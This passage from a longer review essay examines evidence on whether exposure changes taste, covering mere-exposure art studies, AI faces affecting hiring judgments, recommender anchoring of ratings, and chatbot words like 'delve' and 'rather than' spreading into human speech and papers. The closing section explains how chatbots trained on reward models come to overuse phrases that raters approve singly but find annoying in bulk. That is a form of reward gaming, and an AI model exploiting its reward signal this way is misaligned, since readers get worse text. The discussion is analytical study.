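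The paper's abstract, as quoted in Improbable Research's *“Mere Exposure to Bad Art” and The Museum of Bad Art* (2013), says that "mere exposure to bad art makes people like it less". That is a lot to conclude from one painter's work. Kinkade and Millais differ in many ways besides quality, and any of them might explain the result. For instance, people might have tired of the Kinkades sooner because there was less in them to look at. Cutting reports that six of nine published laboratory studies found a stronger mere exposure effect for complex things than for simple ones. A critic could reply that a painting is good partly because it has enough in it to reward a second look.

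People's first impressions may matter too. Cutting cites a 1972 study by Brickman and colleagues in which the effect of seeing abstract paintings repeatedly depended on whether people liked them at first. If viewers disliked the Kinkades from the start, seeing more of them may have strengthened the dislike.

Meskin and colleagues suggest, as a rough test, that a work of art is probably bad if people like it less after seeing it repeatedly. They applied this test themselves when choosing pictures for a follow-up. They had considered using Armen Eloyan's paintings as examples of bad art, but dropped them because they came to like them more over time.

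It is a mistake to choose pictures for an experiment by removing every supposedly bad one that people come to like, because the remaining pictures will confirm that exposure lowers liking for bad art, whether or not it generally does. In a fair test, researchers would decide beforehand which pictures count as bad, for example by asking critics, and then keep all of them.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Cutting compared pictures by the same painters, while Meskin and colleagues compared a respected painter with a derided one. Exposure could make people prefer whichever of two similar paintings they have seen more often, and still make them like a painting less if it doesn't hold up to repeated viewing. If so, a rise in liking after exposure is weak evidence of quality, because familiarity alone can produce it. A fall is also ambiguous, because people get bored. A difference between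 works that people have seen equally often, as with the Kinkade and Millais paintings, is better evidence.

Some of the shift in taste that a generator induces in a panel might then come from the panel discovering merits in the generator's pictures. The company would have some reason to think so if the panel came to like those pictures more but grew tired of other pictures it had seen just as often. A rise in the generator's marks would not be enough to show this.

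### Attractive faces and the candidates beside them

Exposure can also change judgments by contrast. People judge things partly by comparison with what they have recently seen, so seeing several beautiful faces can make an ordinary face look plainer. Around 1980, psychologists demonstrated this with photographs of people.

Contrast and familiarity can push a rating in opposite directions. Suppose the picture panel has looked at very glossy images for months and now sees one with only a little gloss. The picture should score higher than it would have before if the panel has come to like gloss through familiarity, but lower if the panel compares it with the glossier images. The two effects could also cancel out, leaving the score the same even though the panel's taste had changed.

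Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested whether AI-generated faces change how people judge photographs of real ones. They first asked 550 US adults to rate the attractiveness of generated and photographed faces. Participants rated the faces from all 23 generators compared as more attractive, on average, than the photographs, although the prompts had not mentioned looks. The researchers then selected eight of the generated faces with especially high ratings, averaging 5.75 out of 7, and eight photographs of real people for comparison, averaging 2.99.

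A separate group of 570 US adults then assessed applicants for a job as a customer success associate. Each applicant had a written profile and a photograph, but no name. Everyone first assessed the same four candidates, which let the researchers measure how strict each participant was. Twelve of the next twenty profiles were test candidates, which were the same for everyone and had photographs of real people.

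The other eight profiles, mixed in among the test candidates, had different photographs for each of three randomly assigned groups. One group saw the eight ordinary photographs. Another saw the same photographs retouched to smooth and brighten the skin, as a popular photo-editing app does. The third saw the eight AI-generated faces. Each profile's written qualifications were the same in all three groups.

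The table gives the results for the twelve test candidates, whose photographs and qualifications never changed.

| Faces on the other eight profiles | Test candidates advanced to interview | Hireability (1–7) | Trustworthiness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 77.4% | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% | 5.26 | 5.23 |
| AI-generated faces | 72.5% | 5.07 | 5.00 |

Participants who had seen the AI faces would advance about five fewer of every hundred test candidates. After allowing for how strict each participant was, Alvero and colleagues estimate that the AI faces lowered hireability by 0.15 points and trustworthiness by 0.17. The evidence is strongest for trustworthiness. The results for advancement and hireability only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Seeing the retouched photographs made no detectable difference.

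Participants rated the candidates with AI faces slightly more hireable (by 0.16 points) and more trustworthy (by 0.13 points) than those with ordinary photographs, but were not significantly more likely to advance them. This counts against the idea that participants simply spotted the fake faces and became suspicious of every applicant. They could well have recognized the fakes, since people in the earlier rating study had correctly labelled these eight images as AI-generated 79 percent of the time.

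These results are consistent with a contrast effect but do not establish one. If each candidate had suffered by comparison with the previous one, the drop should have been largest just after an AI face. The researchers found neither this pattern nor a drop that grew as participants saw more AI faces. The AI faces also looked more polished and regular than the real ones and had a different ethnic mix. Alvero and colleagues conclude that the exposure mattered, but that the experiment does not show why.

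The retouched group doesn't settle the question either. The retouching was mild, equivalent to a gain of about 0.13 points on an automated 5-point measure of attractiveness, and nobody asked people to rate the retouched faces. Much more attractive photographs of real people might have had the same effect as the AI faces. The researchers also chose the AI faces for their looks, so a typical generator's output might have less effect.

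Hiring decisions measure taste only indirectly. The participants never said how attractive they found the test candidates. They may have found these candidates as attractive as they otherwise would have, but less impressive in a field that seemed stronger. They might also have become stricter in using the scale without changing which candidates they preferred. Pairwise votes would have cancelled out that strictness, but the experiment included none.

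Hiring is mostly not a matter of taste either. The groups judged the same test candidates with the same qualifications, so at least one group must have judged them wrongly on average.

### The same picture with a different label

People's beliefs about a picture also affect how much they like it. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, showed about 300 US adults one of three pictures made with the image generator Midjourney: a woman in a street, a river landscape or a castle in the clouds. They told half that an AI had made the picture and the other half that it was by Mika J. Baker, a human artist whom the researchers had invented. Another 154 people saw no picture.

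Average appreciation, which covered how beautiful and meaningful people found the picture, was 4.32 on a 7-point scale with the AI label and 4.93 with the human one. The difference is about half a standard deviation, which is moderately large for a change of label. Each person saw only one picture, once, so the experiment did not test the effects of repetition.

Seeing a picture with the AI label did not measurably change people's views about whether AI has a mind, can be an artist or threatens human jobs. Among those who saw the label, people who appreciated the picture more were more willing to accept AI as an artist, but the acceptance could have come first. Malecki and colleagues suggest that changing people's minds about AI's mental capacities may take repeated exposure, more time or both.

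The label effect matters for the picture panel, whose members know they are scoring AI output. If they start with a prejudice against AI art and lose it over the year, their marks will rise even if they like gloss no more than before. The December marks would then be more accurate than the January ones, if the standard is what people would approve of when judging without prejudice. Showing some pictures without saying who or what made them would help the company tell a fading prejudice from a growing taste for the style.

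### How long the effects last and how far they spread

Each of the two experiments with AI images took place in a single session, so neither can show whether anyone's standards were different the next day. Cutting waited much longer before testing people, and says that none of the studies in Bornstein's review had delays as long as his. But he tested the students only once, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted beyond the term.

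The art experiments also asked people about the same paintings they had already seen. A student who came to prefer one Monet to another after four glimpses of it may not like similar Monets any more than before. With an image generator, it matters most whether the liking spreads to new works, because nearly every picture is new. Alvero and colleagues did test whether exposure to some faces affected judgments of other faces, but the other faces belonged to job applicants, whose ratings fell.

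None of these experiments showed people pictures in one AI style for weeks and then asked them, after a break, to judge new pictures in that style and in others.

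## Tests of recommender systems on real users

Studies of recommender systems in use can follow thousands of people for months, so they could show whether recommendations change what people like. But most record things that are easier to collect, such as ratings given straight after watching, downloads or time spent on an app, all of which can change while taste stays the same.

### Ratings pulled toward a prediction

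Recommender systems often show people a predicted rating for an item and later ask for their own. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues asked people to rate films they had already rated. People were fairly consistent when they saw no prediction. When the screen showed a prediction one point above or below their earlier rating, their new rating tended to move toward it. They could also tell when a system was distorting its predictions.

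In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) tested whether a prediction shifts people's ratings even when they have just seen the item, rather than rating it from memory. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers showed most of them a made-up rating of either 1.5 or 4.5, presented as a recommender's prediction for them. Some saw it before the episode, some afterward, and others beforehand with a warning that the system was at an early stage and its prediction was tentative.

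| Prediction shown | Before the episode | After the episode | Before, described as tentative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
| Difference in average rating | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average rating of 3.22. The difference of 0.70 is about seven tenths of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for the effect of a made-up number. The difference of 0.25 was too small to distinguish from chance.

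In the second experiment, the team built a working recommender, had each person watch a show they had not seen, and raised or lowered some of the displayed predictions by 1.5 points. People who saw a raised prediction rated the show about half a point higher, relative to the system's real prediction, than people who saw a lowered one. Showing people the real prediction made no difference to the average rating.

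In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes and then 40 more that were shown with predicted ratings. Most of the predictions had been distorted by between 0.5 and 1.5 points. On average, each point of distortion moved a person's rating by 0.35 points. The effect varied a lot from person to person, and a few people showed no sign of following the predictions.

Anchoring can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a member of the picture panel would give a picture 3.5, but the rating page displays a prediction of 4.5. If displayed predictions shift picture ratings as much as they shift joke ratings, the member gives it 3.85. The prediction now seems to be off by 0.65 instead of a full point, although the system has learned nothing about the member's taste.

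This error would fade if the company retrained the system on the new ratings. The next prediction for a similar picture would be 3.85, the member would give it about 3.62, and the one after that would get about 3.54. The inflation lasts only if something keeps pushing the predictions up. If the company always displays one point more than the last rating, the member's ratings settle at an excess *e* over the honest 3.5, where

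$$e = 0.35\,(e + 1), \qquad e \approx 0.54.$$

The member then gives these pictures about 4.04 indefinitely, with no change in taste.

It is less clear whether the predictions changed how much viewers liked the sitcom. A prediction shown after the episode can't have made it more enjoyable to watch, yet it shifted ratings nearly as much as one shown before. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that predictions influence people while they are deciding on a rating. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest additional effect on how much people enjoyed the episode.

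The results for the tentative predictions are evidence against the simplest explanation, that people's ratings move toward any number they have seen. A later journal article, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), concludes that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems. Viewers may have taken a trusted prediction as evidence about their own enjoyment, which is often hard to put a number on. They may also have taken it as a hint about how to use the scale.

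In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), the team then studied different ways of displaying predictions. Bockstedt explains in *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* (Emory Business, 2020) that the bias was much smaller when people saw stars or a thumbs up instead of a precise figure. This suggests that the precise figure itself causes part of the bias, but a thumbs up also tells people less about what the system expects. Researchers could have tested whether the viewers' liking had changed by asking them a week later, without showing them a prediction, which of several shows they wanted to see again.

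### Choices and expectations

In the best-known experiment on popularity and musical taste, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted. The site had no recommender. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly split the other participants into separate groups, whose members also saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song.

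The most popular song differed from world to world. Songs that did very well when listeners couldn't see download counts seldom failed completely, and the least popular ones seldom became hits, but it was hard to predict how the songs in between would do. The worlds had the same songs and, because of the random assignment, much the same mix of tastes. A song's place in a world's chart therefore depended partly on which songs happened to get early downloads there, which makes a bestseller list weaker evidence of public taste than it appears to be.

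Different songs can win in different worlds without anyone's taste changing. Suppose two songs are equally appealing, and 30 percent of the people who hear either one download it. In one world, an early lead brings 60 listeners to the first song and only 20 to the second, so the first gets 18 downloads and the second gets 6. In another world, the numbers are reversed. People in both worlds like the two songs equally, and the download counts have affected only what they listened to. Some people might also download a song because others have, or come to like it more. To separate these explanations, researchers could have people from different worlds rate the same songs later, without showing them the counts.

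A recommendation both brings a film to someone's attention and suggests that they will like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these two effects in a six-month experiment with over 1,000 users of MovieLens. For each user, they randomly divided the 750 films that the site rated most suitable into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It did not recommend films from the second, but the researchers asked about them in surveys, which made users think about those films. The researchers left the third group out of both the recommendations and the surveys.

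Users watched about 1.2 percent of the films that the site neither recommended nor asked about in surveys, 1.4 percent of those that appeared only in surveys, and 3.0 percent of those it could recommend. Drawing attention to a film therefore explains little of the effect, at least if a survey question attracts as much attention as a recommendation.

Aridor and colleagues also asked users what rating they expected to give films they hadn't seen, and how sure they were. When users had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more confident and moved their expected rating toward the site's prediction. Users were also much more likely to open a film's details page if the film was recommended. They seem to have been learning about films, which requires no change in taste. For example, someone who already loves slow westerns has a new reason to watch a film after discovering that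 it is one.

The experiment separates learning from mere attention better than it separates learning from anchoring. Anchoring would also move people's expected ratings toward the number on the screen, and people who are unsure may be more easily influenced. Some of the change was probably real learning, because people also made extra visits to the details pages. But in Chen and colleagues' MovieLens data, the site's predictions were less accurate than people's own guesses. Moving toward the site's number could still help, because combining two imperfect estimates can give a better one than either alone.

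People can also be wrong about their own taste. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, model a consumer whose taste never changes but who has to discover it through experience. The enjoyment from an experience is

$$u = \alpha + x \cdot \beta + \varepsilon,$$

where *x* lists the features of what the person consumed, *β* is how much the person really likes each feature, *α* is a known baseline and *ε* is noise. The person estimates *β* by fitting this equation to everything experienced so far.

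What people learn about their own tastes depends on which features appear together. Suppose a listener gets 2 points of enjoyment from piano and none from a breathy voice, but every song on the playlist has both. The listener gets 2 points from each song and can't tell whether they come from the piano, the voice or both equally. Hearing a few piano pieces without singing would help, but hearing a thousand more songs with both features would not. Della Lena and colleagues prove more generally that recommending what dominates a person's past consumption slows learning, and that breaking up the usual combinations speeds it up.

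A platform could therefore change what people choose, what they expect to enjoy and even what they sincerely say they like, without changing their taste. The model assumes fixed taste, so it can't show that this usually happens. But a study has to rule out this possibility before it can attribute a change in someone's preferences to a change in taste.

### Listening logs, book ratings and a reminder to sleep

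Streaming services record what people choose to hear again, which is better evidence of liking than a single click. Sguerra and colleagues' study of new songs, which found the rise and fall in listening described earlier, used listening data from the streaming service Deezer. It covered 124 songs from seven albums in the two months after their release, and about 125,000 users who started at least one of those songs 40 times or more. A play counted as listening if it lasted 30 seconds.

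The researchers fitted a curve to the chance that a user would keep listening at the *x*th exposure:

$$P(\text{listen}) = \Phi(0.7952 + 0.0048x - 0.0002x^2)$$

The function *Φ* turns the score in brackets into a probability. The fitted probability rises slightly, from about 79 percent at the second exposure to a peak of just under 80 at the twelfth, then falls to about 75 by the fortieth. The researchers note that the curve fits the data imperfectly. Interest in classic rock albums, which most users probably knew already, only declined.

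The study included only people who played a new song at least 40 times, most of whom were fans to begin with, so its results leave out anyone who tired of a song after five plays. A later paper, *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023), covered 52,000 users and included people who had started a song as few as five times. It counted a play only if the user heard more than 80 percent of the song, and it grouped pairings of a user and a song by total exposures. In every group, people finished the song about 62 percent of the time at the first exposure. Interest then rose and fell among people with 17 or more exposures to a song, but only fell among those with 5 to 16.

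The logs can't show how much of the rise in liking was due to repetition, because nobody assigned the exposures at random. People who like a song more tend to keep playing it, so sorting by total plays partly sorts by how much they came to like the song. This could account for some of the apparent evidence that exposure makes people like some songs more and others less.

*Ex2Vec* also makes a useful objection to models in which a person's whole taste moves toward whatever they have just consumed. Someone who discovers the Rolling Stones need not like the Beatles less. Sguerra and colleagues therefore let repeated listening bring one song closer to a user's taste without changing the user's relation to other songs. In such a model, a generator could teach people to like glossy pictures without making them like matte ones less.

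Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for the opposite danger, that a recommender makes it harder for people to leave an old taste behind. The data were about 51 million ratings of books on Amazon from 1998 to 2018. For each reader, genre and period, Rystrøm calculated a score

$$c = \sum_j m_j r_j,$$

where *r* is the reader's rating of book *j*, from 1 to 5, and *m* is how well the book fits the genre, from 0 to 1. A reader counts as having changed preferences when this score goes from unusually high to unusually low, that is, from more than two standard deviations above the reader's recent average to more than two below it. The Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores in between.

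Suppose a reader's score for thrillers spikes, is 12, 11 and 9 over the next three periods, and then collapses. The barrier is the sum of those three scores, 32. If there had been only one period in between, with a score of 12, the barrier would have been 12. Rystrøm found that barriers grew over the twenty years, even after adjusting for how many books people rated along the way.

This score probably doesn't measure how hard it was for a reader to change. Someone who slowly loses interest in thrillers gets a high barrier whether or not a recommender had anything to do with it. The score also treats a reader who gave five thrillers 2 stars each the same as one who gave two thrillers 5 stars each, although the first seems to dislike the genre. The data don't include what Amazon recommended, so they don't connect the trend to the recommender in particular.

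The choice of readers is also a problem, because only 50,626 of roughly 15 million had enough ratings and a large enough drop to count. If a recommender were so effective that people never left a genre, they would have no barrier by this definition, and the average would exclude them. Rystrøm acknowledges that the sample is biased and that the measure may not capture how hard it is to change.

A randomized experiment can identify what a platform caused. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late. For a random tenth of users, the recommender slightly raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000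 of these users with 100,000 others.

The campaign backfired, and users in the first group spent 14.75 percent more time on the app at night during the campaign week than the others did. Only about 18 percent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the others. If the reminders caused the whole difference, the people who received one because of the boost nearly doubled their night-time use. That is a surprisingly large effect for one clip of less than thirty seconds, and it would be good to see another platform repeat the test. In the eighth week after the campaign, the first group's night-time use was still 3.6 percent higher.

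Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. The reminders produced new data about what these users would watch, and the recommender adjusted their feeds. Games rose from 3.92 to about 4.07 percent of recommended videos, while the share for books fell slightly. The subjects that gained most tended to be popular with people who already watched a lot of celebrity videos. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's recommender didn't control, stayed the same, which counts against the idea that the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the platform.

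On this explanation, the recommender discovered tastes that people already had. Users also became slightly more likely to watch what it recommended, across most subjects, which could mean that the recommendations were better matched or that the users had changed. Luo and colleagues favor better matching. However, they measured viewing time, and people may keep watching without enjoying it much.

The effect lasted for two months after the boost ended, but the recommender kept using what it had learned throughout that time. The experiment therefore shows that a brief intervention can have a lasting effect on a feed and on the time people spend on it. It can't show whether any effect would have remained if the recommendations had stopped.

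### After the recommendations stop

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, came closer to testing that. They recruited 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal who didn't know electronic music especially well or like it much. Participants answered questions about the genre and then carried on as usual for four weeks. For the next four weeks, they received a high- or low-diversity mix of electronic music every weekday and a questionnaire every Saturday. The mixes then stopped, and four weeks later they answered the questions one last time.

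Porcaro and colleagues report that the mixes made people more curious about electronic music and more open to listening to it. People's stereotypes of the genre weakened, as did their positive and negative associations with it. The researchers conclude that certain levels of diversity may have long-term effects on attitudes.

The final questionnaire came after a real break, which is rare in this research. But both groups received electronic music, so the random assignment can show only the effect of the mixes' diversity, not the effect of receiving mixes at all. The study ran from May to July, and people might have heard more electronic music in those months anyway. Participants who answer questions about a genre every week may also begin to say they are open to it because they think that is the expected answer. Even a real increase in openness would not show that they liked the music more.

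None of the studies in this section cleanly tests whether a change in taste lasts after the recommendations that caused it stop. Each has only some of the features such a test would need.

Researchers could randomly assign people to one of two versions of a picture feed for eight weeks, one that favors glossy pictures and one that shows a balanced mix. For the next eight weeks, neither group would have a personalized feed, and the researchers would delete the recommender's profiles of the participants. If they kept the profiles, the recommender could bring the glossy pictures back, much as the video platform's recommender kept using what it had learned earlier.

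All participants would judge pictures before the first eight weeks and after the last, without seeing predicted ratings, popularity counts or who made them. The pictures should be new to them, so that the test measures liking for the style rather than for familiar images. The researchers could draw up two sets of pictures. Half of each group would judge the first set before and the second set after, and the other half would do the reverse. Nobody would see the same picture twice, but each group's before and after averages would cover the same pictures.

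If the groups are *G* (glossy feed) and *B* (balanced feed), the estimate of the shift that the glossy feed caused is

$$(G_{\text{after}} - G_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose average ratings of glossy pictures rise from 3.4 to 3.7 in the first group and from 3.4 to 3.5 in the second, balanced group. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.2. The balanced group provides an estimate of how taste would have developed without the favored style. Carroll and colleagues had to approximate this in their simulation by using random recommendations. Participants should also choose between glossy and matte pictures side by side, to rule out the possibility that they have become more lenient toward all pictures.

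Such a study would need only about 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 points, if people's changes in average rating have a standard deviation of half a point. Researchers would have to follow up everyone they assigned, including those who stopped using the feed, because their departure alone can raise the average.

A lasting difference would still have two possible explanations. The glossy feed might have changed people's taste, or it might have helped them discover that they had liked gloss all along, as in Della Lena and colleagues' model. The researchers could show both groups the same long, varied run of pictures and then test them again. If taste is fixed and people were only discovering it, the groups should move closer together as the balanced group catches up. But they might also do so because the new pictures were changing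 everyone's taste in the same direction.

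## Evidence from speech and writing

Chatbots have verbal habits that are easy to count, and hundreds of millions of people read their writing. How people speak and write is only indirect evidence of what they like, but researchers have records of both from years before and after the first popular chatbot. Those records also cover a period when readers began to dislike the chatbots' style.

### "Delve" in podcasts

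Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people noticed how often it used the word "delve". In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) measured such habits. They had several GPT models polish texts from before ChatGPT, then compared the words in the originals and the edited copies. In a set of scientific abstracts, editing by GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380.

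"Delve" also spread quickly through published science, but ChatGPT may have written many of those sentences itself. People can't paste a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation, so Yakura and colleagues studied podcasts. For the enlarged 2026 version of their study, they started with 1.4 million English-language episodes from 2017 to April 2026. They kept episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking, then removed scripted talk with a classifier trained on human judgments of hesitations, repetitions and filler words. This left 824,634 episodes, totaling 737,083 hours. They transcribed every episode with the same program so that a change of software would not be mistaken for a change in speech.

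The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, because a before-and-after comparison would attribute to ChatGPT any rise that had already begun. For every word, they calculated the share of each month's episodes that contained it. They found 100 other words, called donors, whose shares had moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release. They excluded words that ChatGPT uses much more or much less than people do, and the 20 words closest to "delve" in meaning, since someone who says "delve" may be saying it in place of "explore".

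The predicted share for "delve" in month *t* is a weighted average of the donors' shares:

$$\hat y_t = \sum_j \omega_j\, y_{j,t}, \qquad \omega_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \omega_j = 1$$

Here *y* with subscripts *j* and *t* is the share for donor *j* in that month, and *ω* (omega) is the donor's weight. The researchers chose the weights that best reproduced the history of "delve" before the release and kept them fixed afterward. Suppose "delve" was in 2 percent of episodes before the release, and two equally weighted donors were in 1 percent and 3 percent. If the donors later reach 1.2 and 3.2 percent, the prediction for "delve" is 2.2 percent. If podcasters say it in 3.17 percent of episodes, its use is 44 percent above the prediction.

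That was the size of the real rise in science and technology podcasts. The table compares actual and predicted use of "delve" in two periods.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after the release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts, use of "delve" was 7 percent below the prediction in the first period. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis for each of the 100 donor words, as though ChatGPT had favored that word. None of them differed in use from its own prediction as much as "delve" did in science and technology podcasts.

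They also examined 3,535 words from those podcasts. Of the 36 that GPT models overused most, 28 became more common than predicted after ChatGPT's release, though the evidence was strong for only 13. At its peak, the typical word in this group was about 50 percent more common than predicted. "Delve" later fell back, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up. The pattern disappeared when the researchers tested a false, earlier release date using only data from before the real one.

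### Whether ChatGPT was the cause

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) looked for the same effect in a much smaller collection of 1,326 episodes from 17 science and technology podcasts. It compared about 11 million words from before 2022 with about as many from after 2022. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 occurred in the recordings. As a group, these became about 23 percent more common, while a comparison group of synonyms rose by about 3 percent, an increase that could easily be chance. But the rise in "delve" was not statistically significant, and two other supposed AI words, "realm" and "crucial", became significantly rarer.

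The two studies disagree less about "delve" than this suggests, since Anderson and colleagues found a rise of 47 percent and Yakura and colleagues found 44. But the rates Anderson and colleagues published imply only about 32 uses before and 50 after, so the true change could be anything from a slight fall to more than a doubling. The close match may be partly luck, since their later period runs into 2025, when "delve" was already in decline.

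The more serious disagreement is about the cause. Anderson and colleagues point out that they had no estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT, and that many of the words it uses unusually often were becoming more common before 2022. ChatGPT might have picked up an existing trend and strengthened it. Some words also have their own explanations. For instance, people may say "align" more often because they talk more about aligning AI with human values.

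The synthetic control addresses much of this objection because it compares each word with others that had followed a similar trend. It can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of another event at about the same time, but it is hard to think of another event that would have increased the use of words like "meticulous" in podcasts. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may also have affected the donor words, which would make the predictions less accurate. The podcasts also can't show how a speaker acquired a word. A guest who says "showcase" may have got it from a chatbot, from a report that a chatbot edited, or from a colleague who had read such a report.

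### Mugs and cups

Yakura and colleagues tested the most direct of these routes in an experiment where 496 people each played a guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot described one of six pictures, and the participant tried to pick it out and then described the correct picture aloud. The researchers prepared pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair", and randomly chose which word of each pair the chatbot would use.

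During the game, participants used the chatbot's word in 61 percent of the cases where they could have, and the other word in 17 percent. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, they described new pictures for an imagined future player, with no chatbot present. They still used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent. Finally, they saw both words beside a picture and said which they would prefer to use. They chose the chatbot's word 63 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no influence. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

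Random assignment rules out the possibility that the chatbot was merely using words that were already becoming more common. The effect also extended to new pictures, which the experiments on repeated exposure to paintings did not test.

The 63 percent figure is the closest the study comes to measuring liking, and Yakura and colleagues describe it as a shift in explicit preference. But participants might have chosen a word simply because they had just heard and said it several times, so it came to mind easily. They also had a practical reason to keep a word that had worked in the game. The researchers did not ask them which word sounded better, and the experiment took place in one session. To test for a change in taste, the researchers could have asked people a month later to rate the style of sentences that differed only in these words.

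### Turning against a word

Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the level predicted without ChatGPT, perhaps partly because newer models use the word less. In the editing test, the odds ratio for "delve" fell from 380 with GPT-3.5-turbo to 40 with GPT-4o. With GPT-5 it was 0.7, so the edited abstracts contained the word less often than the originals.

If people had only lost a source of "delve", its use should have drifted back toward the prediction. It fell below the prediction, so either speakers avoided the word or the newest models' avoidance of it spread to people. Yakura and colleagues favor the first explanation. Newspapers and social media had made "delve" famous as a sign of AI writing, and people may not have wanted to sound like a chatbot. Anderson and colleagues describe a similar reversal in medical abstracts, where the word fell from about 22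 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025.

This is a problem for any model in which people's taste simply moves toward whatever a system shows them. The history of "delve" looks more like the earlier variant of the two-style model, in which people tire of what is common and no style takes over. But people can avoid a word without disliking it. A scientist may think "delve" is a fine verb and still leave it out for fear that reviewers will suspect AI use. If people had come to dislike the word itself, it should also bother them in a novel from 1950.

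### "Rather than" in research papers

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of the phrase "rather than". The researchers had noticed that new papers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, kept saying what the work did not do, often using this phrase. They counted it in 4,744 papers from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. Its rate rose sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words, and the average paper went from less than one use to eight.

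"Instead of" and "as opposed to" became rarer over the same period, so the rise of "rather than" wasn't simply due to authors drawing more contrasts. When the researchers asked GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol to write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, the drafts contained "rather than" about 1.6 to 2.2 times per 1,000 words. Many of the 2026 authors had probably written with help from such models, so the papers, unlike the podcasts, can't show that the phrase had entered people's own speech.

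Two of the researchers then read 1,000 uses of the phrase without knowing which paper or year each came from, and marked the ones that annoyed them. One marked 11.5 percent of the uses from 2026 and 1.6 percent of those from 2019. The other marked 8.3 percent of the uses from 2026 and none from 2019. If years of overexposure had made these readers dislike the phrase itself, the old uses should have annoyed them too.

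The newer uses seem to be worse in themselves. The annoying ones tended to praise the authors' choice and criticize the alternative, sometimes one that nobody holds. Others backed away from a bigger claim, for example by calling something a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism. Both readers had expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more, and a sentence's topic might sometimes have revealed its date, so the evidence is limited.

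The readers also seldom agreed about individual sentences. One marked 91 of the 1,000 uses as annoying and the other marked 66, but only 19 were the same. Even so, most readers of a new paper may meet something that annoys them. If each use annoys a reader with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a paper with *k* uses contains at least one annoying use is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

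If *p* is 0.115 and a paper has six uses, the median, the chance is 52 percent. Using the actual number of uses in each paper, Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51 percent of the 2026 papers would annoy the first reader at least once and 42 percent would annoy the second.

The phrase "rather than" has also become a cue for AI writing. Two colleagues who had not taken part in the marking for annoyance judged whether short passages were by a person or an AI. They were more likely to suspect AI when a passage contained the phrase, although neither could tell the GPT papers from the 2019 ones better than chance. Zamaraeva and colleagues drafted parts of their paper with an AI model, and report deleting ten uses of "rather than" from its text.

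### Approving one answer at a time

Commercial chatbots learn partly from people's choices between pairs of answers, so it is puzzling that they overuse phrases people find annoying. One explanation is that people like such a phrase when they judge a single answer. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four public collections of choices between answers. In the two judged by people, containing "rather than" raised an answer's odds of winning by 37 and 24 percent after adjusting for length, which means it would beat an otherwise equal answer about 58 and 55 percent of the time. In the two judged by AI models, the phrase made little or no difference.

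The researchers also gave sentences from real papers to four public reward models. All four scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than with a neutral clause of the same length. In three of them, the clause raised the score more in sentences that had annoyed the first reader than in ones that had not.

Both the approval and the annoyance can be genuine. Suppose one use of the phrase adds *b* points to a reader's enjoyment, but every pair of uses in the same text takes away *c* points because the reader notices the repetition. The value of *n* uses is then

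$$V(n) = bn - c\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

With *b* at 1 and *c* at 0.4, one use of the phrase is worth 1 point to the reader, three are worth 1.8, six are worth 0, and eight are worth −3.2. A rater who sees one use in each answer will always report that it helps. A reward model trained on these reports learns to add a point for every use, and a chatbot trained on the reward model will put the phrase everywhere.

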